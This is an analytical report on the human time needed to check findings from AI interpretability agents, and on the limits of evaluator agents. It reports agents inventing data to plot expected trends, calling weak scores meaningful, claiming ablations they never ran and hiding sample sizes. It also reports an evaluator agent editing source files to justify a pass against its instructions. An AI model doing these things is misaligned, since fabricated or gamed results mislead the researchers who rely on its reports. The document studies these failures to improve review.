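# Human effort needed to verify findings reported by interpretability agents

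## What interpretability agents report and how a finding is checked

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers in its mechanistic branch examine activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes an input, and change them to see what effect this has. People have done this by hand for most of the field's history, but some now give part of the work to interpretability agents, which are AI systems that choose, run and interpret experiments on a network and then report a conclusion. Several agents can work on the same network at once. A person still has to spend time deciding whether to believe each finding, meaning each claim in an agent's report.

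### The things agents report on

Single neurons make awkward units of study, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, directions in the space of activations that tend to respond to one recognisable pattern. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, also require that a feature be causally relevant, so that raising or lowering it changes the behaviour tied to the concept. On the common linear picture, the activation vector h for an input x is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions,

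h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

where each φ is a direction and each α measures how strongly that feature is present in x. The survey treats this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a split, with many features available but few active at once. *You and Your Research Agent*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an example from genomics. Goodfire's researchers gave an agent a model of DNA sequences, an SAE for that model and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features. One feature it picked out responds to stretches of the genome that contain ribosomal RNA. The SAE supplies only the feature's direction, so a person or an agent has to write the feature label, in this case "responds to ribosomal RNA".

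Steering tests what a feature causes by adding the feature's direction to the model's activations while the model produces its output. Goodfire's agent steered an image generator by taking the difference between the activations for smiling and frowning faces and adding it to the activations for new images. If the direction captures expression, the expressions on the new faces should change.

A circuit is the set of components that together carry out one task. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, these are mostly attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which transform the information at each position. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) show a very small circuit, a two-layer network that computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens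 so far that are the letter x. An MLP layer marks each x, and an attention head in the next layer combines the marks.

Researchers use activation patching to find out what a component contributes. They replace the component's activation with its value from another input and observe the output. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) give their agent an example with capital cities. A prompt ends "The capital city of Italy is", and the experimenter overwrites one component's activation at "Italy" with its activation at "Austria" from a second prompt. If "Vienna" becomes more likely, the component was carrying the identity of the country. If the output doesn't change, either the component plays no part or both activations hold the same relevant information, and only further prompts can distinguish between the two.

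### One turn of the agent's loop

Haklay and colleagues publish part of a run in which their agent studied one attention head in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The model had to finish sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John have gone to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary".

The surrounding software first gives the agent twenty example sentences. Ten come with measurements of where the attention head attends and which next words its output makes more likely. In the published run, the agent noted that at the final "to" the head attends mostly to the person who is not giving anything. It then wrote down five competing hypotheses. The head might find recipients of gifts, anyone who is not acting, the first name in a pair, a name at a certain distance, or some mixture of grammar and meaning.

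The agent then asked for experiments that could distinguish between these hypotheses: replacing "gave" with "talked to", reversing the order of the two names, adding a third person, and patching from a sentence with different names. The software ran them and returned the results, and the agent revised its hypotheses and asked for more. The loop stops when the agent requests no further experiments and writes a final hypothesis with a summary of its evidence. Here it concluded that the head picks out the human recipient of an action and promotes that person's name as the next word. It added that this specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its tools could have tested. A reviewer has to separate such claims from those that rest on measurements, although the agent states both with the same confidence.

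In a variation on this loop, the agent that Khan and colleagues built must write down, before it runs a test, which result would support its hypothesis and which would refute it. This helps a reviewer somewhat, because they can compare the outcome with a prediction made in advance. If the hypothesis is refuted, the agent treats it as ruled out in the next round. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) applies a similar loop to feature labels, using competing hypotheses and control prompts.

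### What would show a finding to be false

Agents report findings of three kinds, and a reviewer needs different evidence against each.

A **feature label** predicts which inputs will activate the feature, and sometimes what steering with the feature will do. Texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature count as evidence against it, as do texts that activate the feature but don't fit the label. The LessWrong post *Automating interpretability with agents* categorizes the ways a label can fail. A label can be too broad, too narrow, or false. It can describe the text that comes before the feature activates when the feature is actually about the word the model is about to produce. It can also be accurate but too badly written to use.

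A claim about a **component's role in a circuit** is a causal claim. Two standard tests are necessity (removing the component should impair the behaviour) and sufficiency (the circuit alone should still produce the behaviour). The necessity test can mislead. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which first described the circuit behind the Mary-and-John task, reported "backup" heads that take over when the main ones are knocked out. An unchanged output therefore doesn't prove that the removed head played no part. More direct evidence against "this head copies names" would be that the head attends to something else, or that its output doesn't favour the name it attends to.

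A **hidden behaviour** is something a model does, or is disposed to do, that its ordinary outputs don't reveal. Barez and colleagues give deception and side quests as examples. Suppose an agent reports that a chat model has been trained to push one bank's products whenever a user mentions savings. A reviewer can ask both that model and the version from before the training many questions about savings. If the two recommend the bank equally often, the training did not plant the behaviour. A report that a model hides nothing is much harder to check. Although one counterexample would refute it, any number of clean answers would leave it unproven, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present, as Barez and colleagues point out.

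### Five levels of checking

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) divides the evaluation of interpretability research into coherence, reproducibility and generalizability. The same evaluation can also be divided into five levels by what the reviewer has to do, with each level usually taking more time than the one before. In a hypothetical example, an agent reports that "head X copies names" because head X attends to the correct name in 200 sentences and the model does worse on those sentences when head X is knocked out.

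When reading the report, the reviewer asks whether the evidence, taken at face value, supports the claim. Wang and colleagues split their own hypothesis about such heads into two parts: the head attends to the correct name, and it copies whatever it attends to. The evidence for head X addresses the first part, and the knock-out shows that the head matters, but neither shows that it copies. A reviewer who knows what copying would look like in the data can see this without running any code. Reading the report also catches conclusions that contradict the reported numbers. In one case from Bai and colleagues, an agent declared its hypothesis strongly supported although its circuit, tested alone, retained −4.2% of the model's performance. A rerun would return −4.2% again and miss the mistake, which is in the conclusion the agent drew from that number.

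**Reading the code.** Next, the reviewer checks that the code runs the experiments the report describes. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes agents that claim to have run ablation studies (experiments that disable parts of a model) when their code shows they did not. Such a report can still be well written, and the code may run without errors.

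For head X, the reviewer finds the line of code that knocks out the head and confirms that it targets the right one at the right word. The reviewer also checks what the code substitutes for the head's output. Wang and colleagues explain that setting the output to zero is arbitrary, because later layers may rely on the head's average output. They substituted an average taken over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the information about *which* name comes next and keeps the information that a name is due. A reviewer who doesn't know this won't think to question the substitution. Goodfire complains that agents working with scripts leave behind many near-duplicate files with names like "new" and "fixed", so the reviewer also spends time working out which one produced the figures.

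**Rerunning** the agent's code shows whether it produces the same numbers again. This exposes reported figures that the code does not produce, for instance because the agent edited a cell after copying down the result. It also exposes code that fails outside the machine where the agent wrote it. Human-written research has the same trouble; Bai and colleagues found a notebook in one published repository that could not run because the file was malformed. With head X, the reviewer installs the packages, loads the model, starts the run and compares two columns of numbers. Most of this is setup and waiting, and it takes less judgement than the reading.

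In an **independent replication**, the reviewer rebuilds the experiment from its plan without seeing the reported results. Bai and colleagues describe an agent that studied how a model completes acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of how well its circuit matched the model. A replication that followed the written instructions got 0.72, because the agent had computed its figure on only the first 20 examples and had not mentioned this. Rerunning the agent's code gives 0.66 every time, so a rerun would not reveal the problem. A careful reader of the code might notice the "20", but only the rebuilt experiment shows that it changes the result.

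To replicate the finding about head X, the reviewer writes new code, builds the 200 sentences and decides anything the plan left open, such as which average to use. Checking the report this way takes almost as many hours as a person would need to produce the finding without an agent. The reviewer mainly saves the time spent searching, because the agent has already picked the head and the experiment.

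**Testing it on new inputs or another model.** A claim can pass the first four levels even if it holds only for the sentences the agent used. *Interpretability in the Wild* called the head in the published run above a "name mover". But *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) reports that the known name-mover heads implement many other relations. The head from the published run also copies capital letters in the circuit for completing acronyms. So "copies names" was true of every sentence in the original task but is too narrow a description of the head.

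The reviewer tests head X on cities, colours and initials, or looks for its counterpart in another model, which requires a separate search because heads in different networks don't share a numbering. The tests may run quickly, but most of the reviewer's time goes into thinking of cases the agent missed, and there is no obvious point at which to stop.

A second AI system, an evaluator agent, can do part of this work, but a person then has to decide how far to trust its report as well.

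### Why a passing test is not enough

Much of this checking takes little human effort in software. A developer who asks an agent for a sorting function can write a test that feeds in 3, 1, 2 and expects 1, 2, 3, and the agent can keep revising its code until the test passes. Goodfire writes that research has "no such verifiable reward". Nobody can write down the expected result for head X in advance, because the purpose of the experiment is to find it.

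Code can run without an error and still support a false conclusion. Goodfire has seen agents generate synthetic data and plot the trend they expected when they could not fix a bug. Other agents presented an F1 score of 0.5 out of 1 as "meaningful signal", or accepted a perfect score that came from a mistake. Bai and colleagues describe validation code that checked whether an item appeared in a list instead of whether the task itself was valid. Even a correctly coded method can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses the same Mary-and-John task to examine an "interpretability illusion" that can arise from patching only part of an activation.

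Tests of necessity and sufficiency both yield numerical scores, and Barez and colleagues propose further measures, such as whether a result holds under a new random seed or a paraphrase of the input. These tests are worth running and can be automated. They establish that a component matters and how reliably, but whether "copies names" is the right description of what it does remains a matter of interpretation, and that description is the part of the report readers will remember and use.

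Bai and colleagues timed people reviewing complete pieces of interpretability research, but review time is hard to interpret without knowing how long the same work would take by hand. If a person must check every report before anyone can rely on it, review may limit the pace of research, and faster agents may only lengthen the queue. The gain from automation then depends on the ratio of review time to the time needed to do the work by hand, and on how many reports pass review.

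## What researchers say about the time spent producing and checking findings

Interpretability researchers rarely publish how long their work took. One of the few figures for the human hours needed to produce a finding without an agent comes from *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a post Anthropic published alongside two papers on circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic reports that it takes "a few hours of human effort" to understand the circuits behind a prompt, even if the prompt is only tens of words long.

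### What a circuit costs by hand

Anthropic's method produces an attribution graph, which shows the features active on one prompt and how strongly each influences the others and the model's next word. A graph can contain hundreds of features even after software has removed the weakest. A person looks at texts that activate each feature and the words it promotes, then groups features that seem to have the same role into a "supernode". For example, when Claude has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, some features represent Texas and others represent Austin as its capital. Anthropic's researchers tested this interpretation by swapping the Texas features for California ones, and the model's answer changed to Sacramento.

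Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, describe such interpretation as ad hoc and say it requires "extensive researcher-driven analysis". They built software to automate it, but they don't say how many hours it takes by hand. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, say that fully annotating a graph takes one to two researcher-hours, but they cite one of Anthropic's 2025 papers for that figure. It is therefore a more precise statement from the same team, and nobody seems to have measured the time again in 2026.

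Both figures probably understate the time needed to produce a finding that other people could rely on. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a 2025 review by 18 researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues explain that an annotated graph is only a hypothesis about a circuit, which researchers then have to validate with interventions. Each graph also covers a single prompt. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds any two numbers, and finding the general rule often means studying many related prompts. In many cases the features miss so much of the computation that the researcher can't trace the important circuit at all. The hours spent on those failures should count towards the time needed to produce findings by hand, but the published figures don't appear to include them.

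Team sizes are even harder to turn into hours. Anthropic's paper applying the method to ten behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku has 27 authors, but the author list doesn't show how long each of them worked, and some presumably built tools that later studies can reuse.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported on Claude agents that ran their own alignment experiments. As a human baseline, two of its researchers spent seven days iterating on four of the most promising existing methods, which comes to 14 researcher-days if both worked on nothing else. The work was not circuit analysis, but it shows how much the relative burden of review depends on the size of the task. An hour of review would take at least half the time an agent saves on a graph that takes a person two hours, but would be a very small fraction of a two-week project.

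### What Goodfire's researchers report about Scribe

Mark Bissell, Michael Byun and Daniel Balsam wrote Goodfire's account after several months of using agents for interpretability. Their post mentions GPT-5, so it dates from August 2025 or later. Scribe, the company's agent, searched the *E. coli* genome and rediscovered a feature for ribosomal RNA. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already found this feature in Evo 2, the genomics model, and included it in their preprint. Anyone checking Scribe's result could compare its figure with the published one and see that both showed feature 2812. The check took little effort because other people had already done the work by hand.

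Most useful findings won't have a published answer to check against. In another trial, Scribe identified an eigenvector (a direction that a matrix only scales) that Goodfire could use to prune weights from an image model and reduce unwanted memorization. To check this, a reviewer would have to prune the weights, measure memorization before and after, and confirm that the model still handled other images properly. Goodfire calls the result surprisingly useful but doesn't say how long anyone spent confirming it.

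The company concludes that "human verification is the main bottleneck to scaling experiments performed by research agents". It therefore designed Scribe to keep each experiment's code, results and commentary together for reviewers in one notebook, with a timestamp and a descriptive name.

Review can be a bottleneck even when checking a report takes far less time than producing it by hand. If agents produced forty reports every night, and each took half an hour to check, one researcher would need twenty hours to check them and would fall further behind every day. This would be true even if each report would have taken a person eight hours to produce, sixteen times as long as checking it. Goodfire's statement is consistent with either this situation or one in which checking takes nearly as long as doing the work. Without hours, it is unclear which situation Goodfire is in.

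Goodfire builds these agents, released part of its tooling with the post and invited readers to apply for jobs, so it had reasons to choose flattering examples. Its admission that its staff can't check results as fast as agents produce them is somewhat more credible because it is less convenient for the company. That is still the impression of one company's staff, working with models from 2025.

### What it takes to catch the three errors

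Goodfire says its agents are biased toward optimism and sorts the resulting errors into "shortcutting", "p-hacking" and "eureka"-ing. A reviewer needs a different check for each type of error.

Shortcutting includes plotting invented data instead of real results. Rerunning the code won't reveal this, because it will plot the same invented data again. The reviewer has to trace the plotted numbers back to their source file and confirm that it holds real measurements. If the agent wrote down what it did and why, searching its transcript may be enough. Otherwise, the reviewer has to follow the data through every step of the code.

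Goodfire uses "p-hacking" for weak or negative results that an agent presents as good ones, such as the F1 score of 0.5 that one agent called meaningful. The F1 score combines precision P, the share of flagged items that really are positive, with recall R, the share of positive items that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Whether an F1 score of 0.5 is good depends on how common positive items are. If half of all items are positive, a classifier that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of about 0.67, so a score of 0.5 is worse than doing no analysis. If only one item in twenty is positive, flagging everything scores about 0.10, and 0.5 might be a real result. The reviewer therefore needs the proportion of positives, which the report may not mention. Selective reporting takes more work to check. When an agent highlights the one input in a hundred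 that worked, the reviewer has to find the other ninety-nine, which may exist only in the logs.

"Eureka"-ing means mistaking a bug for a breakthrough. A reviewer who sees 100% accuracy should look for a leak, such as test examples that also appear in the training data or an input that contains the answer. The reviewer can test for the second kind by shuffling the labels before the code builds its inputs. If accuracy stays near 100% instead of dropping to chance, the code is putting the answer in the inputs.

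Each of these checks may be quick for someone who already suspects the error. But the reviewer doesn't know in advance which reports are bad, so they have to run the same checks on the sound ones too.

Goodfire has tried several ways of using critic agents for part of the checking. One critic reviews a finished experiment and lists errors and limitations. Another watches the run and intervenes when it spots an attempted shortcut. A researcher can also chat with a critic about an experiment in progress. In one such session, GPT-5 read the transcript and found an error in experiment code written by Claude Sonnet 4. Goodfire doesn't report how many errors its critics catch or miss, or how often they raise false alarms. Reviewers can usefully start with a critic's warnings, but they don't yet have a basis for skipping a report because the critic found nothing wrong.

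The company also runs several agents on the same open-ended question and treats agreement between them as a form of replication. However, agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate research teams. When the agents disagree, someone has to read several notebooks to find out why.

### Does validation debt stay shallow?

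Goodfire calls the backlog of unreviewed work "validation debt" and says it can be deep or shallow. Coding agents can create deep debt by building an application too complicated for the people overseeing them to understand. Those people then can't fix or extend it themselves, so they go back to the agents, which add more code that nobody understands. Goodfire says experiments create only shallow debt, because an unreviewed result doesn't stop a researcher from working on related questions.

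That seems right as long as nobody uses the result. But Goodfire says that researchers often launch several parallel experiments immediately after an initial success, and that models are good at proposing these follow-ups. Suppose the code behind the hypothetical report that head X copies names knocked out the wrong head. Five follow-up experiments that reuse this code will also study the wrong head, and their results may agree with the original report, which would make the error look like a well-supported finding. Somebody then has to review six reports instead of one, or at least work out which of them depended on the faulty code.

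A longer chain of findings is more likely to contain an error. If each finding has a 90% chance of being right when all the earlier ones are right, the chance that all five findings in a chain of five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

Human researchers can decide to check a result before they build on it. In Anthropic's April 2026 project, the agents shared findings and code with one another to work out what to try next, so one agent's mistake could influence several others before any person saw it.

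Failed experiments can need checking too. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, had an agent search for better ways of using interpretability tools to predict a model's decisions. It ran 78 experiments in about 25.5 hours and discarded more than 45 of the ideas it tried. Every experiment received an accuracy score, so the researchers didn't have to read each one to judge it. But if a bug had lowered a good idea's score, the result would have looked like any other failure, and the agent would have moved on. This is a realistic worry, because the agent found and fixed a bug involving random seeds in the evaluation code during the run.

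Good records can make unchecked findings easier to manage. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), an agent that generated theorems kept a registry of its approaches and their status, and the platform saved its prompts, messages and tool calls. Someone who discovers an error can use such records to find the work that relied on it, but the records don't make the original check any faster.

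I would therefore put the boundary somewhere other than where Goodfire puts it.

Debt is small while a result is unused and grows once other work depends on it, whether the result is software or an experiment.

### Disagreement about where the human hours go

In a November 2025 talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, the researcher Chenhao Tan identified the same bottleneck as Goodfire. He said the difficulty was no longer getting agents to run experiments but "reviewing and trusting them". He called the field a "dream problem" for research agents because most experiments need only a model and some computing power, many claims can be tested causally, and the toolkits already exist. General-purpose coding agents could already look for a circuit when asked.

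Tan concluded that automation won't advance interpretability unless people automate some of the evaluation. He and his colleagues were building an evaluator agent, MechEvalAgent, so they had an interest in presenting review as the main problem. But he admitted that nobody knew how to evaluate the evaluator. He also said that human reviewers disagree about what it means for a finding to generalize, and more hours of checking might not resolve that. Tan presented the work with Xiaoyan Bai, whose team timed human reviewers, so the talk and that study are not independent sources.

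Some accounts from 2026 agree with him. *Formally Verified Autoresearch* reports that working out which approaches advanced, failed or were abandoned "requires substantial review", and that long runs can produce apparent progress that doesn't survive scrutiny. Formal verification lets software check the steps of a proof, but a person still has to work out what the agent achieved and where to direct it next.

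*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) makes a stronger claim about research with agents in general: reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer must first reconstruct the author's logic. If that were true of whole findings, reviewing a finding would take longer than producing it by hand, and agents would save no human time. The essay gives no timings to support the claim, and the claim can't hold everywhere, since comparing Scribe's feature with the published one was surely quicker than finding the feature. The essay's warning about tired reviewers is more useful. A researcher who trusts the agent too much may only skim a plausible report, so a short review time can mean either that the report was easy to check or that nobody checked it properly.

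Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, agrees with Tan that AI is rapidly taking over technical execution, but he sees the main bottleneck as turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. He thinks much of the scarce human time goes into choosing the experiment, before there is any report to check. The two positions overlap somewhat, since a reviewer also has to judge whether an experiment addressed the right question.

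In the *Pando* run, Zhong and colleagues logged 22 human inputs, 15 about setup and process management and only three about research direction. After 21 experiments without progress, they told the agent to try more radical approaches, and it soon devised a method that beat the strongest existing tool on their calibration set. Later they encouraged "ground-breaking ideas from first principle", and the agent spent four and a half hours on ideas that all made performance worse. These two cases are too few to settle whether human direction helps.

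Another response to the bottleneck is to have people review far fewer results. Patel and colleagues used a language model to annotate 1,000 attribution graphs and another to rate how interesting they were. They looked at ten themselves and found two interesting. At the rate they cite, annotating all 1,000 by hand would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours. Their software costs about five cents for a heavily pruned graph, or roughly $50 for the set, excluding the ratings. But no person looked at the other 990, so the number of interesting graphs the filter missed is unknown. The findings from the two interesting graphs are also still hypotheses. In one, features related to rivers were active when the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests planning, but testing that would still require an intervention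 on those features.

### What the logs of agent runs record

Several 2026 projects published logs of what people did during an agent's run, but these mostly record interventions, which are a poor guide to the time spent checking. Zhong and colleagues list three inputs of code, one of which was a rewrite that made their evaluation software five times faster. An input that restarted the agent counts the same, although it probably took far less time.

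*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) lists every intervention in a research programme where the agent interpreted the results. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 active hours before submitting a draft, while the human only set an access key and opened the terminal. An AI system reviewed the drafts. An estimate of a few minutes of human work is accurate for the run, but it leaves out the time a reader would need to decide whether to believe the paper.

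*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes research in which agents did all the engineering and people intervened mainly for logistics, such as providing credentials. Human experts who then read the results still found substantial problems. One criticized an agent for generalizing from limited experiments, calling it "a huge leap". In its own final review, the agent had raised a related doubt about how much its negative result established. Such self-criticism might help a reviewer decide where to look first.

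Agents' timekeeping also needs checking. In three of the five runs in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its deadline by up to 260 seconds. The researchers took all their timings from the separate management software's records.

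## How long people take to review a complete piece of research

Bai and colleagues appear to be the only team that has measured how long people take to check interpretability results, a time that logs of agent runs leave out. Three people reviewed finished projects by working through a fixed checklist, trying to reproduce the results and writing down what was wrong. A review took 2.2 hours on average. The study was mainly meant to collect human verdicts to compare with those of MechEvalAgent, the team's evaluator agent, and the timings were a by-product.

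### The projects and the checklist

The reviewers had 30 projects, ten of each of three kinds. In the replications, a research agent had to test a hypothesis from a well-known study, such as the one on the indirect-object circuit or one on a small network that learned modular addition. In the open-ended projects, the agent got only some suggested methods and a broad question, such as how a model represents sarcasm or why a model struggles to write a specified number of words. The other ten projects were repositories that human researchers had published alongside their papers, on topics such as editing facts in GPT models and how a chess network refines its evaluation of a position.

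The research agent ran on Scribe, Goodfire's notebook tool. Its instructions required a plan, the code, a walkthrough of the code and a report, so the reviewers got tidier material than many agents produce. Human researchers rarely publish a plan, and for the human researchers' repositories, Bai and colleagues extracted the goals and methods from the papers.

The checklist has 23 pass-or-fail items. Nine concern coherence, such as whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the code carries out the plan, whether the effects are large enough to matter, and whether the report gives error bars or significance tests. Four of the nine cover whether the agent followed its instructions, and the reviewers skipped these when reviewing human work. Eleven concern reproducibility. They cover whether each block of code runs and computes what it should, whether someone else can rebuild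 the experiment from the plan and the walkthrough, and whether the rebuilt figures fall within 5% of the originals. The last three concern generalizability, and one successful example on a new model, a new input or a similar task is enough to pass each.

This covers every level of checking, from reading the report to trying the finding on another model, but it doesn't cover the last level in much depth.

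### Hours per project

| Kind of project | Average human review time | MechEvalAgent's typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent replications of published work | 1.0 hour | under 30 minutes |
| Agent studies of open questions | 2.3 hours | under 30 minutes |
| Human-written repositories | 3.35 hours | about 1 hour |

The 2.2-hour average includes the human-written repositories, which took longest to review because they contain more code and more complicated documentation. The average for the 20 projects that an agent produced is 1.65 hours. These are hours per report, and one report can contain several findings.

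Bai and colleagues attribute the short reviews of replications to well-defined setups and smaller codebases. The answers were also already in the literature, which probably helped. A reviewer of an open-ended project first has to understand a hypothesis and a method the agent came up with, so 2.3 hours is the better guide to how long it takes to check something new.

An hour allows only about two and a half minutes per checklist item, including reproducing the experiment. Bai and colleagues remark that the reviewers' comments tended to be general, probably because the reviewers had limited time to inspect the work thoroughly. The timings therefore describe a review that missed things, and it is unknown how much longer a review that caught nearly everything would take.

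The published figures are averages only. They don't show how much review times varied within each group of ten, or whether the times include waiting for a model to load or an experiment to finish.

All three reviewers helped write the paper. They already understood the checklist and the format of the projects, so outsiders, who would have to learn both, would probably be slower. Only one person reviewed each project, so we can't tell how much two reviewers would have differed in their verdicts or speed. Bai and colleagues also didn't time anyone doing the same research by hand, so we can't compare the time spent reviewing the agent's report on sarcasm, for example, with the time a person would have needed to investigate sarcasm without the agent.

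Reviews of larger projects can take far longer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the reviewers had already spent months on the same research questions as the agents. The researchers say that reviewers grading in this depth spend "days on the review", which is one reason they studied only two papers. They did not time the reviews, but the comparison suggests that the two-hour figure applies to small circuit studies with standard methods.

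Nobody appears to have repeated the timing study since February 2026. Haklay and colleagues, who published a month later, consider manual evaluation impractical for automated interpretability and looked for a protocol without human judges.

### What the reviewers and the evaluator agent found

MechEvalAgent flagged at least one reproducibility failure in more than 90% of the projects and at least one coherence failure in 80%. Both figures overstate the problems in the research.

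The coherence figure mostly reflects missing error bars and significance tests. All 20 agent projects and four of the ten human repositories failed that item. That makes 24 of 30, or 80%, so every project that failed on coherence failed this item. More serious faults were less common. In 23% of projects the code didn't match the plan, and in 23%, possibly including some of the same projects, the report didn't justify its key choices. The published averages imply that only one project's conclusion contradicted its results.

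The reproducibility figure includes errors that the research agent had already corrected. An agent's notebook keeps its failed attempts, so a block that crashed on a mismatched array counts as a failure even if the next block fixed the problem. Such a crash is not evidence against the finding, but the reviewer has to read further to find that out.

The three people found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent reported 67 of these, missed the other 20 and raised 51 that the people had not. If all 138 are genuine, the people found 63% of them and MechEvalAgent found 86%. One can also make a rough estimate of how many failures both sides missed. If one side's chance of catching a failure didn't depend on whether the other had caught it, the expected number would be

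20 × 51 / 67 ≈ 15.

The true number is probably higher, because a subtle error is likely to be hard for both.

Some of the 51 extra failures may not be genuine. The reviewers rated MechEvalAgent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but no outside judge settled the disputes. Some disputes were about how to read the checklist. For example, reviewers and MechEvalAgent agreed about redundant code in only 30–40% of projects, mainly because MechEvalAgent failed agents for copying the same block to run it on different inputs, which the reviewers accepted. The appendix also reports about 4.6 issues per project as unique to MechEvalAgent, which would total 137 instead of 51. Because 137 is so close to the combined total of 138, this figure may be a mislabeled count of all failures.

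The human reviewer was wrong in at least one dispute. The reviewer criticized an agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without a reason, but the code switched models only if the first one failed to load.

The 67 failures that both people and MechEvalAgent found are better evidence that it can detect real problems than the agreement rate that Bai and colleagues emphasize. Human and evaluator verdicts agreed on more than 80% of items in every part of the checklist, but people reported only about three failures per project. If each failure was one checklist item, an evaluator that passed everything would have agreed with them about 85% of the time without finding any problems.

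### Two faulty circuit reports

The report that claimed strong support from a score of −4.2% came from the replication of the indirect-object study. The research agent scored its circuit by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one:

performance retained = 100 × (average difference with the circuit alone) / (difference with the full model)

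A circuit that fully performed the task would retain about 100%, and one that favored neither name would retain 0%. The negative score means that, on average, the agent's circuit slightly favored the wrong name.

MechEvalAgent failed this project on four of the five consistency items. The conclusion contradicted the result, the circuit had no useful effect, key choices lacked a justification, and there were no error bars. The project passed the fifth item because the agent had carried out every step of its plan. The human reviewer also failed the project on justification but wrote only that the justification was "insufficient". MechEvalAgent's comment would be more useful to anyone correcting the work, because it gives the number. However, three of the four failures come from the same bad result, so the count of failures overstates the number of separate mistakes.

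A reviewer can find this error by reading the report, but one in a hurry might instead compare the agent's conclusion with the published one, which is the quickest way to check a replication. This report would probably have passed that check. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion from its training data. If so, its agreement with the literature was not evidence that its experiment had worked.

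The acronym report was harder to check. Its correlation of 0.66 came from 20 examples and rose to 0.72 on the full dataset. The human reviewer found nothing wrong with the report. MechEvalAgent rebuilt the experiment three times without access to the report and found circuits that overlapped with the original one. However, the correlation differed from the reported value by more than 8% in all three runs, which is outside the 5% tolerance.

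The larger sample gave a better score, so the agent had not picked examples to make its circuit look better. The difference may not matter. If each example contributes one data point, a correlation of 0.66 from 20 examples has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.85, and 0.72 is well inside it. Hiding the sample size was a fault in the report, but the circuit could still be right. With an error bar in the original report, the reviewer could have seen how imprecise the figure was without rebuilding the experiment.

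### Can a reviewer skip running the code?

Bai and colleagues also tested two restricted versions of MechEvalAgent. One read only the final report, and the other could read the whole repository, including the code, but couldn't run anything. Agreement with the human reviewers fell to about 45% on average, and both versions marked too much work as failing.

Bai and colleagues scored the version that couldn't run code only on execution, replication and generalizability, where running the code matters most, so I wouldn't conclude from this that reading code is nearly worthless. An evaluator that can't run a block has little basis for judging whether it runs. If it defaults to "fail", its scores will often differ from those of a person who ran the code successfully.

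Reading does much better in an experiment from *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025). They studied two AI systems that carry out research and write complete papers. To keep the systems from relying on memory, they invented a task of sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. They looked for four faults: choosing convenient benchmarks, leaking test data into training, misusing metrics, and selecting which results to report after seeing the test scores.

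A language model that audited only the final papers classified 51% of cases correctly, with an F1 score of 0.48. When it also had the logs and code, it classified 74% correctly, with an F1 score of 0.75. The logs helped most with choices made during the research, such as which experiments to report, and the code helped with faulty implementations. Both research systems sometimes made up their own datasets or used only part of the data they were given without saying so in the paper, which is the same sort of omission as in the case of the 20 acronym examples.

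A human reviewer therefore has good reason to read the logs and code even without time to run anything. The number of hours this saves is unknown, because neither team timed people reviewing from the report alone.

### Errors in the evaluator agent's verdicts

MechEvalAgent is built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and has some of the same faults as the agents it checks. In early runs it sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues nearly ended the problem by tightening the instructions, and they also restricted the agent's access to files and used version control to catch changes.

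Other departures from instructions are harder to notice. When MechEvalAgent had to copy and rerun the exact code, it occasionally ran only some of the functions or changed the copy without saying so. A pass then applies to code the research agent didn't write. MechEvalAgent also sometimes broke an explicit checklist rule by marking a corrected block as redundant, while acknowledging in its explanation that the block fixed an earlier error.

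Where the checklist is ambiguous, the evaluator tends to choose a pass. Bai and colleagues call this a reluctance to give negative feedback. They ran each evaluation three times and recorded a failure if any run reported one, which makes the evaluator stricter but also lets in more false alarms. Suppose that a single run misses 30% of real failures and wrongly fails 5% of sound items, and that the runs err independently. Under the any-run rule, the evaluator misses

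0.3³ ≈ 3%

of real failures and wrongly fails

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

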